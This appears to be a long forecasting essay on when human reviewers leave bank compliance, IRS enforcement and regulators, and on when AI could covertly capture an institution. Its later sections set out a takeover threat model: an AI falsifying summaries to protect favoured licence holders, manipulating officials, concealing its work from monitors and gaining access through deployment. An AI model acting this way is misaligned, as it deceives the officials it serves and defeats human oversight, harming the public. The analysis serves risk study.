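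Employment figures are more neutral but not specific enough to compliance. The Financial Services Skills Commission's *Annual Skills Report 2026* says British financial services headcount fell 5 percent in 2025, even though vacancies rose slightly, and that firms had become less likely to replace people who left. That fall covers every kind of job, and may be partly due to cost-cutting or moving work abroad. *A Workforce Transformed* cites a February 2026 press report that Barclays was cutting dozens of jobs in a drive towards AI and offshoring, and another report of a forecast that AI will put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk by 2030. Neither figure separates out compliance staff. Some firms told the Skills Commission that they were hiring in risk and compliance, mainly at senior levels.

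A bank that loses a fifth of its compliance analysts each year and doesn't replace them can shrink the team by more than half in four years without dismissing anybody. There would be no announcement, so anyone who waits for news of layoffs may miss the change.

### Why banks move more slowly than the models

Liability will probably delay the handover to AI more than anything else. If a bank's customer, such as a café, turns out to belong to a drug gang, the authorities will pursue the bank, not the company that made the AI. In Britain a bank must also appoint a money laundering reporting officer, whom the regulator approves and can penalise personally. She will want decisions she can explain, and at first she will want human analysts to support them. But her liability is a stronger reason to keep a person signing off on decisions than to keep analysts reviewing the cases. If the AI system's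 record looks better than the analysts', she may come to feel safer relying on it without them.

Banks also test a model before they let it make decisions, and models now change faster than many banks can test them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. A bank that took six months to approve Opus 5 would finish months after Opus 5.5 came out. Banks have further duties after they approve a model. Kroll, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, tells firms to test their systems with invented fraud cases and to have simpler software or people ready to take over if the AI fails. A bank that prepares this kind of backup needs to keep some trained analysts.

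False alarms are the best reason to automate, since analysts spend most of their day on innocent customers, but false alarms also make a system's quality hard to judge. The example bank's analysts close 99 percent of their alerts, so a program that closed every alert without reading it would agree with them 99 percent of the time. A serious test has to concentrate on the 300 alerts a month that analysts pass on, as well as any they should have passed on but didn't. Collecting enough of these may take many months.

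Cost works less simply than the price of AI suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a task takes if an expert checks the AI's answer and redoes the work when it isn't good enough:

expected time = AI's time + checking time + (share of tasks redone × time to do the task unaided)

An unaided expert took 404 minutes on average, and checking GPT-5's work took 109. GPT-5 alone was about 90 times as fast as the expert, but the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast because the expert had to redo about 61 percent of the tasks after checking them. If that share fell to 15 percent, which is close to GPT-5.5's rate of losses, the same formula gives a process about 2.3 times as fast, with checking taking up more than 60 percent of the remaining time. As AI improves, checking therefore becomes the largest remaining expense. A manager looking for savings will eventually ask whether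 it is necessary, and the person doing it may be the last one who opens the original records.

Regulators could speed up or slow down this change. The trade site Banking Dive reports that the FCA's Mills Review, published in June 2026, predicts AI will become more autonomous and more central to how firms operate, and that regulation will strongly affect how quickly this happens. The FCA has also worked with firms including Barclays and UBS to test AI in money-laundering and identity checks, according to eFinancialCareers.

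### Why the analysts may go first

Most of these obstacles to automation are weakest for first-level analysts. They do the shortest and most repetitive tasks, and there are so many of them that automating their work saves far more than automating anyone else's. No law requires an individual analyst's signature. WorkFusion, quoted by eFinancialCareers, describes the traditional compliance department as a pyramid with a wide base of these analysts, and says AI can do much of their work. This is again a vendor's claim, but here it fits the evidence on what AI can do.

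The Skills Commission is more reassuring about jobs. It expects people to oversee AI agents, closely at first and less closely as confidence grows. Many analysts might well stay employed in that role, but they would catch far less if they approved lists of an agent's conclusions without opening records like the café's.

Losing the analysts would later affect the jobs above them too. The news site Transformer points out in *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* that new employees learn by doing routine tasks. Banks often recruit investigators from their analysts. If the example bank stops hiring analysts in 2028, by the early 2030s it may struggle to replace an investigator who retires, and an AI system will be the easy alternative.

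### Exit dates for the example bank

Suppose the bank is in Britain, and in December 2026 it is about to start a trial of an AI agent on its alerts. When the analysts stop handling alerts then depends on how long three stages take. Running the agent alongside the analysts and approving it might take 6 to 18 months. Letting it close low-risk alerts without anyone reading them might take another 6 to 12 months, and extending that to all other alerts a further 6 to 24. Low-risk alerts would then pass to the agent between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029, and the rest between the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2031. The stage lengths are judgements, as are the other dates in the table, which are rougher.

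| Job | Exit date | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, low-risk alerts | End of 2027 to mid-2029 | AI can probably do the work already; these alerts are numerous and mistakes in them seem cheap |
| Analyst, all other alerts | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 | Testing is slow because real cases are rare; the bank may keep a few analysts as a fallback |
| Investigator | 2029 to 2034 | Cases are longer and need information from other people; five salaries are a small saving; fewer analysts are available to promote |
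| Internal auditor | 2030 to 2036 | The job exists to give the board an independent check; AI could examine every closed alert instead of 200, which would make human sampling look outdated |
| Reporting officer | 2032 at the earliest, perhaps never | The law requires a named person, and one salary is a trivial saving |

The early dates assume that models keep improving quickly and that the regulator accepts unread alerts. The late dates allow for a scandal in which an AI system misses a major money launderer, after which banks bring people back for several years. A bank that has already finished its trial could be a year or more ahead of the first two dates, and a small building society with a dozen analysts might take much longer.

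The reporting officer still has to sign, so the exit date for the bank as a whole could be decades away or never come. But analysts can close an alert without her signature, so for the great majority of alerts the relevant date is when the analysts exit. After that, people would check only the small sample that auditors review.

The bank could replace much of this guesswork by counting each month the alerts for which a person opened the original records. Its case-management software probably logs that already. Today the count would be 30,000. If it fell to 12,000 while the bank still employed 90 analysts, the shift to AI would be well under way, though the staffing figures would hardly show it.

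## Estimating when government enforcement loses its people

At the example bank, the analysts will stop opening records once an AI agent does it instead. A government agency can lose its people before any AI is ready, because a new administration wants a smaller government or the money runs out. The agency still reaches its exit date, even if nobody takes over the work. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, lost more than a third of its main enforcement staff in about fifteen months, while most of its AI projects were still in development.

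### The Internal Revenue Service

Two groups of staff do most of the enforcement at the IRS. Examination staff audit tax returns, and collection staff pursue tax that the agency already knows somebody owes. At the end of September 2024, the two groups had 27,217 people between them. By 10 January 2026 they had 17,517, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. TIGTA is the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the agency.

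AI had little to do with the IRS's staff losses. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) counts 31,273 departures from the IRS between January 2025 and January 2026, and more than two thirds of those who left had accepted offers to resign and stay on the payroll for months. About 33 percent of revenue agents, the auditors who examine financial records, left. Nearly all the people the IRS then hired for its taxpayer service division answer telephones. The IRS also moved 1,173 employees to that division for months at a time, more than half of them from senior grades. Employees on such a transfer keep their official position, so an auditor moved this way would still be counted as an auditor while doing no audits.

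The IRS started 30 percent fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than the year before, and 27 percent fewer of people with incomes above $400,000. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), a tax site's account of the same TIGTA study, adds that the division for small businesses and the self-employed started no audits from March 2025 until the end of September, because managers didn't know what staff they would have. In effect, the division had passed a temporary exit date for new cases, though it still employed thousands of people. TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) found that checks on tax-exempt bodies had also decreased, again mostly because of changes in staffing and resources.

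| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits of partnerships started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collection | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
| All enforcement revenue | $86.1 billion | $98.7 billion | $93.8 billion |

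The fall in IRS staffing looks less dramatic over a longer period, because the usual comparison starts from a peak in 2024, when the agency hired heavily with money from the Inflation Reduction Act. Staffing in January 2026 was about 13 percent lower than in 2023. According to Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, TIGTA now describes the agency's total headcount as consistent with historical levels, but warns that the cuts came fast and took many experienced people. An agency can also gain staff and still do less of the work that matters here. Partnership audits had their steepest fall in 2024, while the IRS was still growing, partly because of a reorganisation and delays in training.

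The IRS is therefore a long way from its exit date, but it shows how fast a government can move towards one when it wants to. Government Executive (2026) reported in March that the new staffing level of about 75,000 was not based on any empirical assessment of how many people the job needs. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, replied that he had never seen a justification for the larger number under President Biden either, which is a fair point about how governments usually set these numbers.

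### How revenue can rise while audits fall

Treasury officials told Reuters in April 2026 that enforcement revenue had risen 12 percent in the first five months of the new fiscal year, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The same story reports that the IRS opened more than 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, which can be true even if revenue rose.

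Suppose a plumber files a return showing that he owes $8,000, and then doesn't pay. Software can send him letters until he does. A builder owes the same amount but has left his cash jobs off his return, so it looks fine and no letter goes out. The IRS will probably learn what he owes only if somebody goes through his books. If the agency sends more letters and examines fewer books, it will collect more from people like the plumber and miss more people like the builder, and the total it collects may well rise for several years.

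Collection brought in 87 percent of IRS enforcement revenue in fiscal 2025. The IRS had paused several kinds of automated notice during and after the pandemic. It restarted them in February 2024, and revenue from automated notices rose nearly 12 percent within the year. Audits take years to finish, so some of the money arriving now comes from cases that a larger staff opened. The agency can also concentrate its remaining auditors on the biggest taxpayers. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026) notes that a fairly small number of corporate audits still produced very large adjustments.

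The losses are harder to see. The IRS estimates that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, 77 percent of it because people and businesses reported less than they owed. TIGTA also cautions against concluding from the staff figures that the people who left weren't needed. The unit that runs automated collection took in $14.1 billion in fiscal 2025 and ended the year with 2,857 employees, compared with $12.7 billion and 4,828 employees a year earlier. The restarted notices account for some of the increase, and TIGTA counted the staff at the end of the year, after many who had helped bring in the money had left.

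Revenue is close to useless as a sign of covert capture. If an AI system steered auditors away from a few favoured builders, the plumbers' payments would not change. Total tax receipts wouldn't reveal it either, since they rise with wages and prices. They reached a record $5.6 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026).

### The AI that was supposed to help

TIGTA (2025) noted in October that Treasury leaders expected AI to make up for some of the departures. Officials have since said that technology will let fewer people carry out investigations, but they haven't published a comprehensive plan for it, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Accountant.

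The best account of the IRS's use of AI is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and 77 of them were still in development. Of the 43 meant to find fraud or unpaid tax, 18 were in operation. In most of these, the software gives a taxpayer a risk score or recommends an audit, but officials still decide whether to go ahead and how to resolve the cases they open.

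The cuts also removed people who were building the AI. The IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three quarters of its staff, counting contractors. A technology team stopped or paused support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to replace those it had lost. It accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole federal government, where many AI specialists were recent hires and so the easiest to dismiss.

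GAO reports that an official said the IRS might never deploy a model that ranks tax returns for audit, because there might be nobody left to do the audits. The timing of staff departures had nothing to do with the software, so estimating when the AI would be good enough would not have helped a forecaster predict when the agency would lose its people.

The IRS has since started using AI agents, beginning in November 2025 in its legal office, its appeals office and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, according to *IRS deploys AI agents* (Axios, 2025). The last two handle cases from taxpayers who think the agency has treated them wrongly, so an agent that sorted those cases would be sorting complaints about the IRS. By September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and hadn't yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).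 The following month, the agency's chief pushed for an "AI-first IRS". Headcount had hardly changed despite more than 4,000 hires during the year, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026).

If an agency loses its staff before it hands their work to AI, the AI's work is harder to check. The example bank can run its agent alongside 100 analysts and compare the results, but an agency that has lost its auditors has few people to compare the software with. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits will mean less data on how audits turn out, which they need to train their models. The same data would help them distinguish a model that has learned to find tax cheats from one that consistently overlooks certain people.

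### An order from the top in the United Arab Emirates

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making", which on its face means AI deciding alone. The government will judge ministers and directors partly on how quickly they adopt AI agents. This gives them a personal reason to adopt a system they are unsure about, while an American agency head with the same doubts can usually wait.

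The first services to be automated are ones people request. In May the cabinet approved a list of services in four groups, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Neither announcement mentions police, inspectors or any other enforcement, but detector jobs could still be automated. If the business services include permits, the clerk who reads the applications has much the same job as the clerk in the licensing agency.

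By May the government had set up a taskforce, told each ministry to form a team and set targets, and launched a programme to train 80,000 employees. These are preparations, and the announcements include no service already running on agents. It is also unclear how anyone will measure the 50 percent. A ministry could get there by converting many small services, such as address changes, without replacing any inspectors, or by converting a few large ones, which could leave almost nobody reading applications.

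The training programme suggests that the government intends to keep its staff, but they may still lose direct access to the evidence. Alongside the April announcement, the cabinet adopted a policy that makes digital records the official source of core data for government services. The policy is sensible and saves people from submitting the same document repeatedly. But an official who doubts an agent's summary will then check it against a digital record, which only helps if the agent can't alter that record.

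If the plan succeeds, some Emirati services could reach their exit date by the spring of 2028. Governments often miss such deadlines, and two years is very little time to redesign half of a state. Still, ministers with a deadline may shorten the adoption lag considerably even if they miss it.

### Regulators whose caseload outgrows them

An agency can also reach its exit date with a full staff, if its work grows faster than its people can read it. Britain's FCA regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, and the government has decided that it will also supervise lawyers, accountants and company-formation businesses for money laundering. That adds about 60,000 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). With the same number of staff, each supervisor would have more than two and a half times as many firms to watch. The new firms will presumably need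 less attention than a bank, and the FCA may hire, but PYMNTS is probably right that people alone won't be able to handle the extra work.

The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June 2026 that the regulator was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day. That is too much for people to read, so software has long selected what they see. An agent could also look into a suspicious trade and drop the matter before any supervisor heard of it. For now, the FCA describes the technology as working alongside human judgement, and "exploring" does not make clear whether a trial has begun.

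The reform also removes some detectors directly. About two dozen professional bodies, each with its own staff, currently share the money-laundering supervision that the FCA will take over. They may not be very good at it, but an AI system trying to protect a crooked law firm today would have to get past different people from those who watch accountants. After the change, it would face the same regulator and the same software in both professions.

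American bank supervisors are also adopting AI, though it is hard to tell how extensively. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's public list of AI uses grew from 54 to 129 in a year, and that 26 of them belong to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. If a bank's analysts and its supervisor both leave the first review to AI, a customer's payments could pass both reviews without a person opening the records.

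### How far AI has spread in US agencies

US federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI, so the United States is the easiest large government to track. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69 percent in a year and five times the number in 2023. Better reporting explains some of that growth. Large agencies account for 76 percent of the total, while 11 small agencies reported 60 uses combined. Among uses with a reported stage of development, nearly 60 percent were pilots or at an earlier stage.

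A single date for when people leave government enforcement would mean little, because agencies differ so much in how they use AI. Law enforcement makes up 54 percent of the Justice Department's listed AI uses and 36 percent of Homeland Security's, while a small regulator may have only a tool for summarising meetings.

The inventories are weakest on the systems that matter most here. Agencies must give extra information about "high-impact" uses, such as how they tested them and how people can appeal, but more than 85 percent of those in operation lack some of it. The definition has also narrowed, from AI that significantly influences an outcome to AI that is "the principal basis" for one. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed 32 uses from the category with stricter requirements, including machine learning that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, they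 explained that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

That may be accurate. An FBI agent presumably decides what to do about each threat that reaches her desk. But a rule that applies only to the final decision doesn't cover the threats that the software ranked lowest.

### Police and soldiers

Software alone can't search a warehouse or hold a suspect. To replace police officers and soldiers, a government needs robots or drones as well as AI, and it has to buy them in large numbers, maintain them and trust them around the public. Physical enforcement will therefore usually lose its people later than office work does, probably by years. Armed drones may be an exception, because the machines are already in use and a strike needs a person only to approve it.

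Choosing enforcement targets is office work, which AI can take over much sooner than the physical work. Brookings mentions Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro. People still carried out the raid. Police work could divide in the same way, with software choosing which addresses officers visit.

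Those officers could still refuse, as some South Korean soldiers did in 2024, but an officer with only a name, an address and a risk score cannot easily tell whether the software selected that person for a good reason.

### How to date an agency

An estimate starts with at least five years of staffing figures for the people who handle original evidence. Total headcount can hide their loss, because an agency can replace auditors with telephone staff. Extrapolating from a recent decline is also unreliable. If the IRS had kept losing examination and collection staff at the rate of those fifteen months, it would have none by the spring of 2028. But most of that fall came from resignation offers that a government can't repeat indefinitely, and total headcount levelled off in 2026.

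Budget plans show where the trend in enforcement staffing is likely to change, usually a year or more before people leave. The IRS used up its extra enforcement money at the end of 2025, and its estimated enforcement spending for fiscal 2026 is $5.1 billion, 29 percent less than the year before. Reuters found that the agency's budget projection implied the loss of another 5,000 enforcement jobs over the coming year. These figures are intentions, since legislatures change budgets.

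Contracts can also show how an agency plans to use AI. About 80 percent of the IRS's AI uses involved some contracting, and a tender often has to describe what the software will be allowed to do. The key detail is whether it may close a case or only score it. Once a contract lets the software close cases, the exit date for those cases is probably a year or two away, regardless of how many officials remain.

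Inventories are a useful cross-check, but they are late and incomplete. The IRS publicly reported 49 AI uses in December 2024, when its internal list had 107. GAO found that several tools for building criminal cases were on neither list. Another tool, which monitors the agency's own employees for suspicious behaviour, took from November 2022 to June 2025 to appear on the internal list. Such software may mistake a clerk for an insider threat if she opens dozens of files outside her normal work to check a pattern she has noticed.

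The most direct measure is the share of decisions that an agency issues without a person having read the evidence. Few agencies publish it, but an outsider can estimate the most that people could be reading:

share read = (number of readers × files each can read) ÷ files received

Suppose the licensing agency receives 1,000 inspection reports a month and has 20 officials who can each read 50, so they can read them all. The agency then freezes hiring and loses 10 percent of its officials a year, while the number of reports grows by 10 percent a year. Even without AI, officials can read at most 55 percent of the reports after three years and 37 percent after five. If in the fourth year the agency buys a system that closes the nine in ten reports it classifies as routine, the share officials read immediately drops to 10 percent, though managers will say, correctly, that half of the reports it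 closes would have gone unread without it.

The count has to include decisions not to act. People who received automated welfare debts in Australia could complain about them, but a company that escapes an inspection has no reason to mention it.

Applying this to the IRS gives the estimates below. They are judgements, and their ranges are wider than those for the bank because elections can move them in either direction.

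| Work | Exit date | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Automated collection notices | Already passed | Software sends the letters |
| Audits by post | 2028 to 2034 | The evidence is all documents, and leaders want an "AI-first" agency; the loss of AI staff and tight budgets slow it down |
| Audits in the field | 2032 to 2042 | Auditors visit businesses and question people; the number of audits could fall very low long before the last auditor leaves |
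| Searches and arrests by tax investigators | 2035 at the earliest, perhaps never | They need a physical presence and legal authority, though AI may choose the suspects much sooner |

The dates for field audits are the least reassuring in practice, because the IRS could keep a few hundred excellent auditors until 2042 but have them all work on the largest corporations. In that case, they would have stopped auditing the builder with the cash jobs in about 2030.

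## Estimating when AI could covertly capture an institution

Staffing figures, contracts and case logs help a forecaster estimate when people will leave an institution's detector jobs. There is nothing comparable for the capability date, because a successful covert capture would leave no record to count. A forecaster can still ask what a system would need and date each need separately. In the licensing agency, where the AI system omits failed tests to protect two owners' plants, it would need five things:

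- *Sustained planning.* The system has to favour the same owners for months, and adapt when the agency changes its forms or a clerk starts asking questions.
- *Knowledge of the institution.* It has to know whose signature matters and who reads the complaints.
- *Persuasion.* Officials have to accept recommendations they might otherwise doubt.
- *Concealment.* Its work has to pass for honest work, even with the people who check it.
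- *Access.* What it writes has to reach the agency's decisions.

If a system needs all five, the capability date depends on whichever comes last:

capability date = latest of the dates for planning, knowledge, persuasion, concealment and access

This is a simplification, because a system with a lot of one can manage with less of another. For example, a system that closes cases by itself doesn't need to persuade anyone to close them.

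### Access comes from deployment

The other four improve mainly as companies train better models, but access depends on the institution. Even an excellent AI planner can't steer the licensing agency if the agency uses it only to correct the grammar in letters. So no single capability date applies to all institutions. Two similar agencies could have dates ten years apart because one bought a system to summarise its files and the other didn't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a very persuasive AI may still have no way to reach the people it is supposed to persuade.

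An AI system could also hack into an institution, and this risk is not purely theoretical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But an AI system would keep control over licences only if officials kept using what it produced. At most institutions, AI will probably gain access through ordinary deployment sooner than through hacking.

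AI may be able to covertly capture AI companies before other institutions, because these companies' newest models can work inside the company before anyone outside has them. But these companies also employ the people best equipped to notice a covert capture.

A system with all five would be able to capture the agency. Whether it would try, or would wait for a better moment, is a separate question, and so is how far good behaviour learned in training would carry over to a job like this.

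### Planning over months

METR also publishes the most widely used measurements of how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is how long the task takes an expert, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unsupervised, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

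Horizons grew very quickly in 2026. In January the longest was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

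Suppose capturing the licensing agency is as hard as a task that takes one expert six months, or about 1,000 hours. Going from 40 hours to 1,000 takes between four and five doublings, so models would reach that level around spring 2028 if the trend continued.

Measurement errors would change this date only a little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date by about four months. Reliability matters more, because a system that fails half the time would probably get caught. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked its panel about 80 percent success, the longest horizon at that level was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 50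 percent horizon of about 12 hours. If that gap persists, requiring 80 percent success would delay the date by nearly a year.

The largest uncertainty is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with results OpenAI and Google have published for their internal research tasks. At 80 percent success, the METR-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Closing a gap that size would take about five more doublings, which moves the date for the licensing agency from the spring of 2028 to the autumn of 2029. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. If horizons on real work double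 only about every seven months, roughly the pace Cotra gives for software tasks between 2019 and 2025, the date becomes the second half of 2032.

Extrapolating is also risky because equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows yet how hard it will be to go from a week to six months. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

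On the other hand, capturing an agency may not be one long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of the licensing system's work is similar, since each summary takes minutes. The long task is noticing that somebody has become suspicious and changing course, which is more like debugging a complicated program, where every fix reveals another problem. In an agency where nobody asks questions, the system would rarely have to do this, so the six-month assumption is too demanding.

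### Knowledge of the institution

METR designs its tasks so that someone with no background can attempt them. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to a day's work by a new employee or a freelancer, and METR warns that it doesn't mean AI can do what an experienced professional does in a day. Capturing an agency depends heavily on knowledge these tests leave out, such as which supervisors approve things without checking and which ones call the plant.

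Much of this is in writing, though. A system that reads every file, and perhaps the staff's email, could see more of how the agency reaches its decisions than any single official does. It would probably learn how the agency works within months of getting access. It would have the most trouble learning what nobody writes down. For example, no document would have warned it about the clerk who happened to compare a summary with the original report.

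### What the persuasion experiments imply for officials

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far of AI against human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

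In everyday use, covert persuasion has been far weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation was about ten times as effective.

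Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest a reason for the difference. Their AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A covert persuader can't make 37 claims about one policy without revealing that it is arguing for something, and it has to wait for the subject to come up.

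Secrecy does have an advantage. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policies studied. But losing opportunities to argue seems to hurt a covert persuader much more than hiding its intent helps.

This suggests that officials' general opinions are fairly safe from AI persuasion. An AI system that spent months hinting that chemical safety rules are too strict would probably change few minds, and the change might not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects in studies haven't appeared in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology.

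However, the licensing system only has to convince an official that one plant passed its pressure test, not change her opinion about chemical safety, and the belief only has to last until she renews the licence. It also doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up, because she works on licences all day. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A false summary is manipulation, and neither experiment was designed to measure how well manipulation works on officials.

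The closest evidence is a secondary result from Hackenburg and colleagues. Whether participants felt that the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. But they were chatting online with no documents in front of them, and an official who opens the original report could do much better at spotting false claims. AI is probably already persuasive enough to mislead officials who rely on summaries, though it may never be persuasive enough to mislead those who still read the originals.

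### Concealment

Public evidence is thinnest on concealment. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming in tests. The conclusion about underperformance also depended partly on OpenAI's own answers to questions about whether the results could be misleading. These findings were reassuring about detection in mid-2025, but today's models are much more capable.

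Later that year, METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) described a plan for the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk that people lose control of advanced AI, and work to measure how well automated monitoring performs. Until such work produces figures for current models, any estimate of when AI could conceal its actions is largely a guess.

Laboratory results are also hard to apply to an office. METR's evaluators could examine a model's reasoning and were looking for deception. The licensing clerk sees only finished summaries and has many other tasks, so deceiving her should be easier. But a laboratory test is short, whereas the licensing system would have to avoid suspicion for months across thousands of files, any of which somebody might check. Known cases of AI deception, like known cases of fraud, also exclude any that went undetected.

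### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of general AI progress could serve as a proxy for the parts that are hard to measure. A recent one comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" during 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey gives much later dates for a broad milestone.

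| Forecast | What it predicts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, if it happens this century |
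| Forecasting Research Institute | AI succeeds 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | Median of 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters |

(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.)

The second and third rows describe similar abilities, but their dates are about twenty years apart. Some of the gap reflects evidence that appeared after the institute polled its panel in the spring. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of a METR report in November. By their account, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Their most aggressive forecast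 in August had given less than a 4 percent chance of a figure that high by November.

This relies heavily on one estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project's dates have also changed. According to FutureSearch, two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, pushed back their dates for highly capable AI during 2025 and then brought them forward in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

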